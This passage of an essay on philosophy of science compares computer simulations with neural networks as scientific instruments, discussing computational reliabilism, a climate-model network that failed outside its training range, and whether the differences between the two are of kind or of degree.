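Opacity is also a different problem from the lack of a specification. A verifier can bound the error of a network that solves the heat equation, even if the network is opaque. A credit score that adds up five numbers is easy to understand, but there is no equation to check its weights against. Reading a model can still reveal a false assumption, as when researchers found that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective.

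### Can a good record replace understanding?

People trust many instruments because they have worked well in the past. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea into computational reliabilism, the view that a person may justifiably believe a result from a reliable simulation without understanding every step. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses how this view could apply to machine learning. Evidence of reliability includes verification and validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a history of success. A network without equations lacks code verification, so the other evidence has to compensate.

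Buijsman and Durán point out that the theory does not include a rule for combining these kinds of evidence, or for deciding the range of cases in which a model counts as reliable. They describe a network that replaced a parameterization in a climate model. It was very accurate on test cases, but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. Its accuracy on the test cases therefore did not show that it would be reliable in the warmer climates that the climate model might have to predict.

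Any record of past successes has the same limit because, like a random sample, it supports conclusions only about similar cases. A theory can support predictions about very different cases if its equations still hold there. The philosopher Kawamleh gives this as a reason to prefer climate models that represent physical processes. But hand-adjusted formulas can also fail outside the conditions in which modellers tested them.

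Symons and Alvarado want stronger grounds for trust, including established theory and good engineering as well as empirical evidence. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, they argue that trust in a method does not automatically extend to a device built with it. Well-established equations are not enough reason to trust a simulation, just as the reliability of mathematics is not enough reason to assume that someone is good at it. Each simulation, like each neural network, therefore needs its own evidence.

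### A difference of kind or of degree?

Simulations and networks differ in how thoroughly people can test them, how well people understand them and how much trust their past success justifies, but these are mainly differences of degree. The difference is one of kind when only examples or observations determine the correct output, although this does not separate all simulations from all networks.

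| Program | What determines the correct output? | How can its makers reduce the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-equation solver | The equation | Refine the grid, with a known rate of improvement |
| Network that solves the heat equation | The equation | Train further, with no known rate |
| Network that predicts molecular energies | Quantum-mechanical calculations | Train on more calculations, with no known rate |
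| Climate model | Equations of motion, plus adjusted formulas for clouds | Refine the grid and readjust the formulas |
| Network that predicts loan defaults | What borrowers go on to do | Collect more data and retrain |

Engineers now also combine the two. The network that failed in warmer seas was trained on a more detailed but much slower physical model. That model also supplied reference outputs for conditions outside the training data, so researchers could find the failure without observations of warmer seas. In this respect the network had a fuller specification than a cloud formula that modellers adjust by hand to match observed weather.
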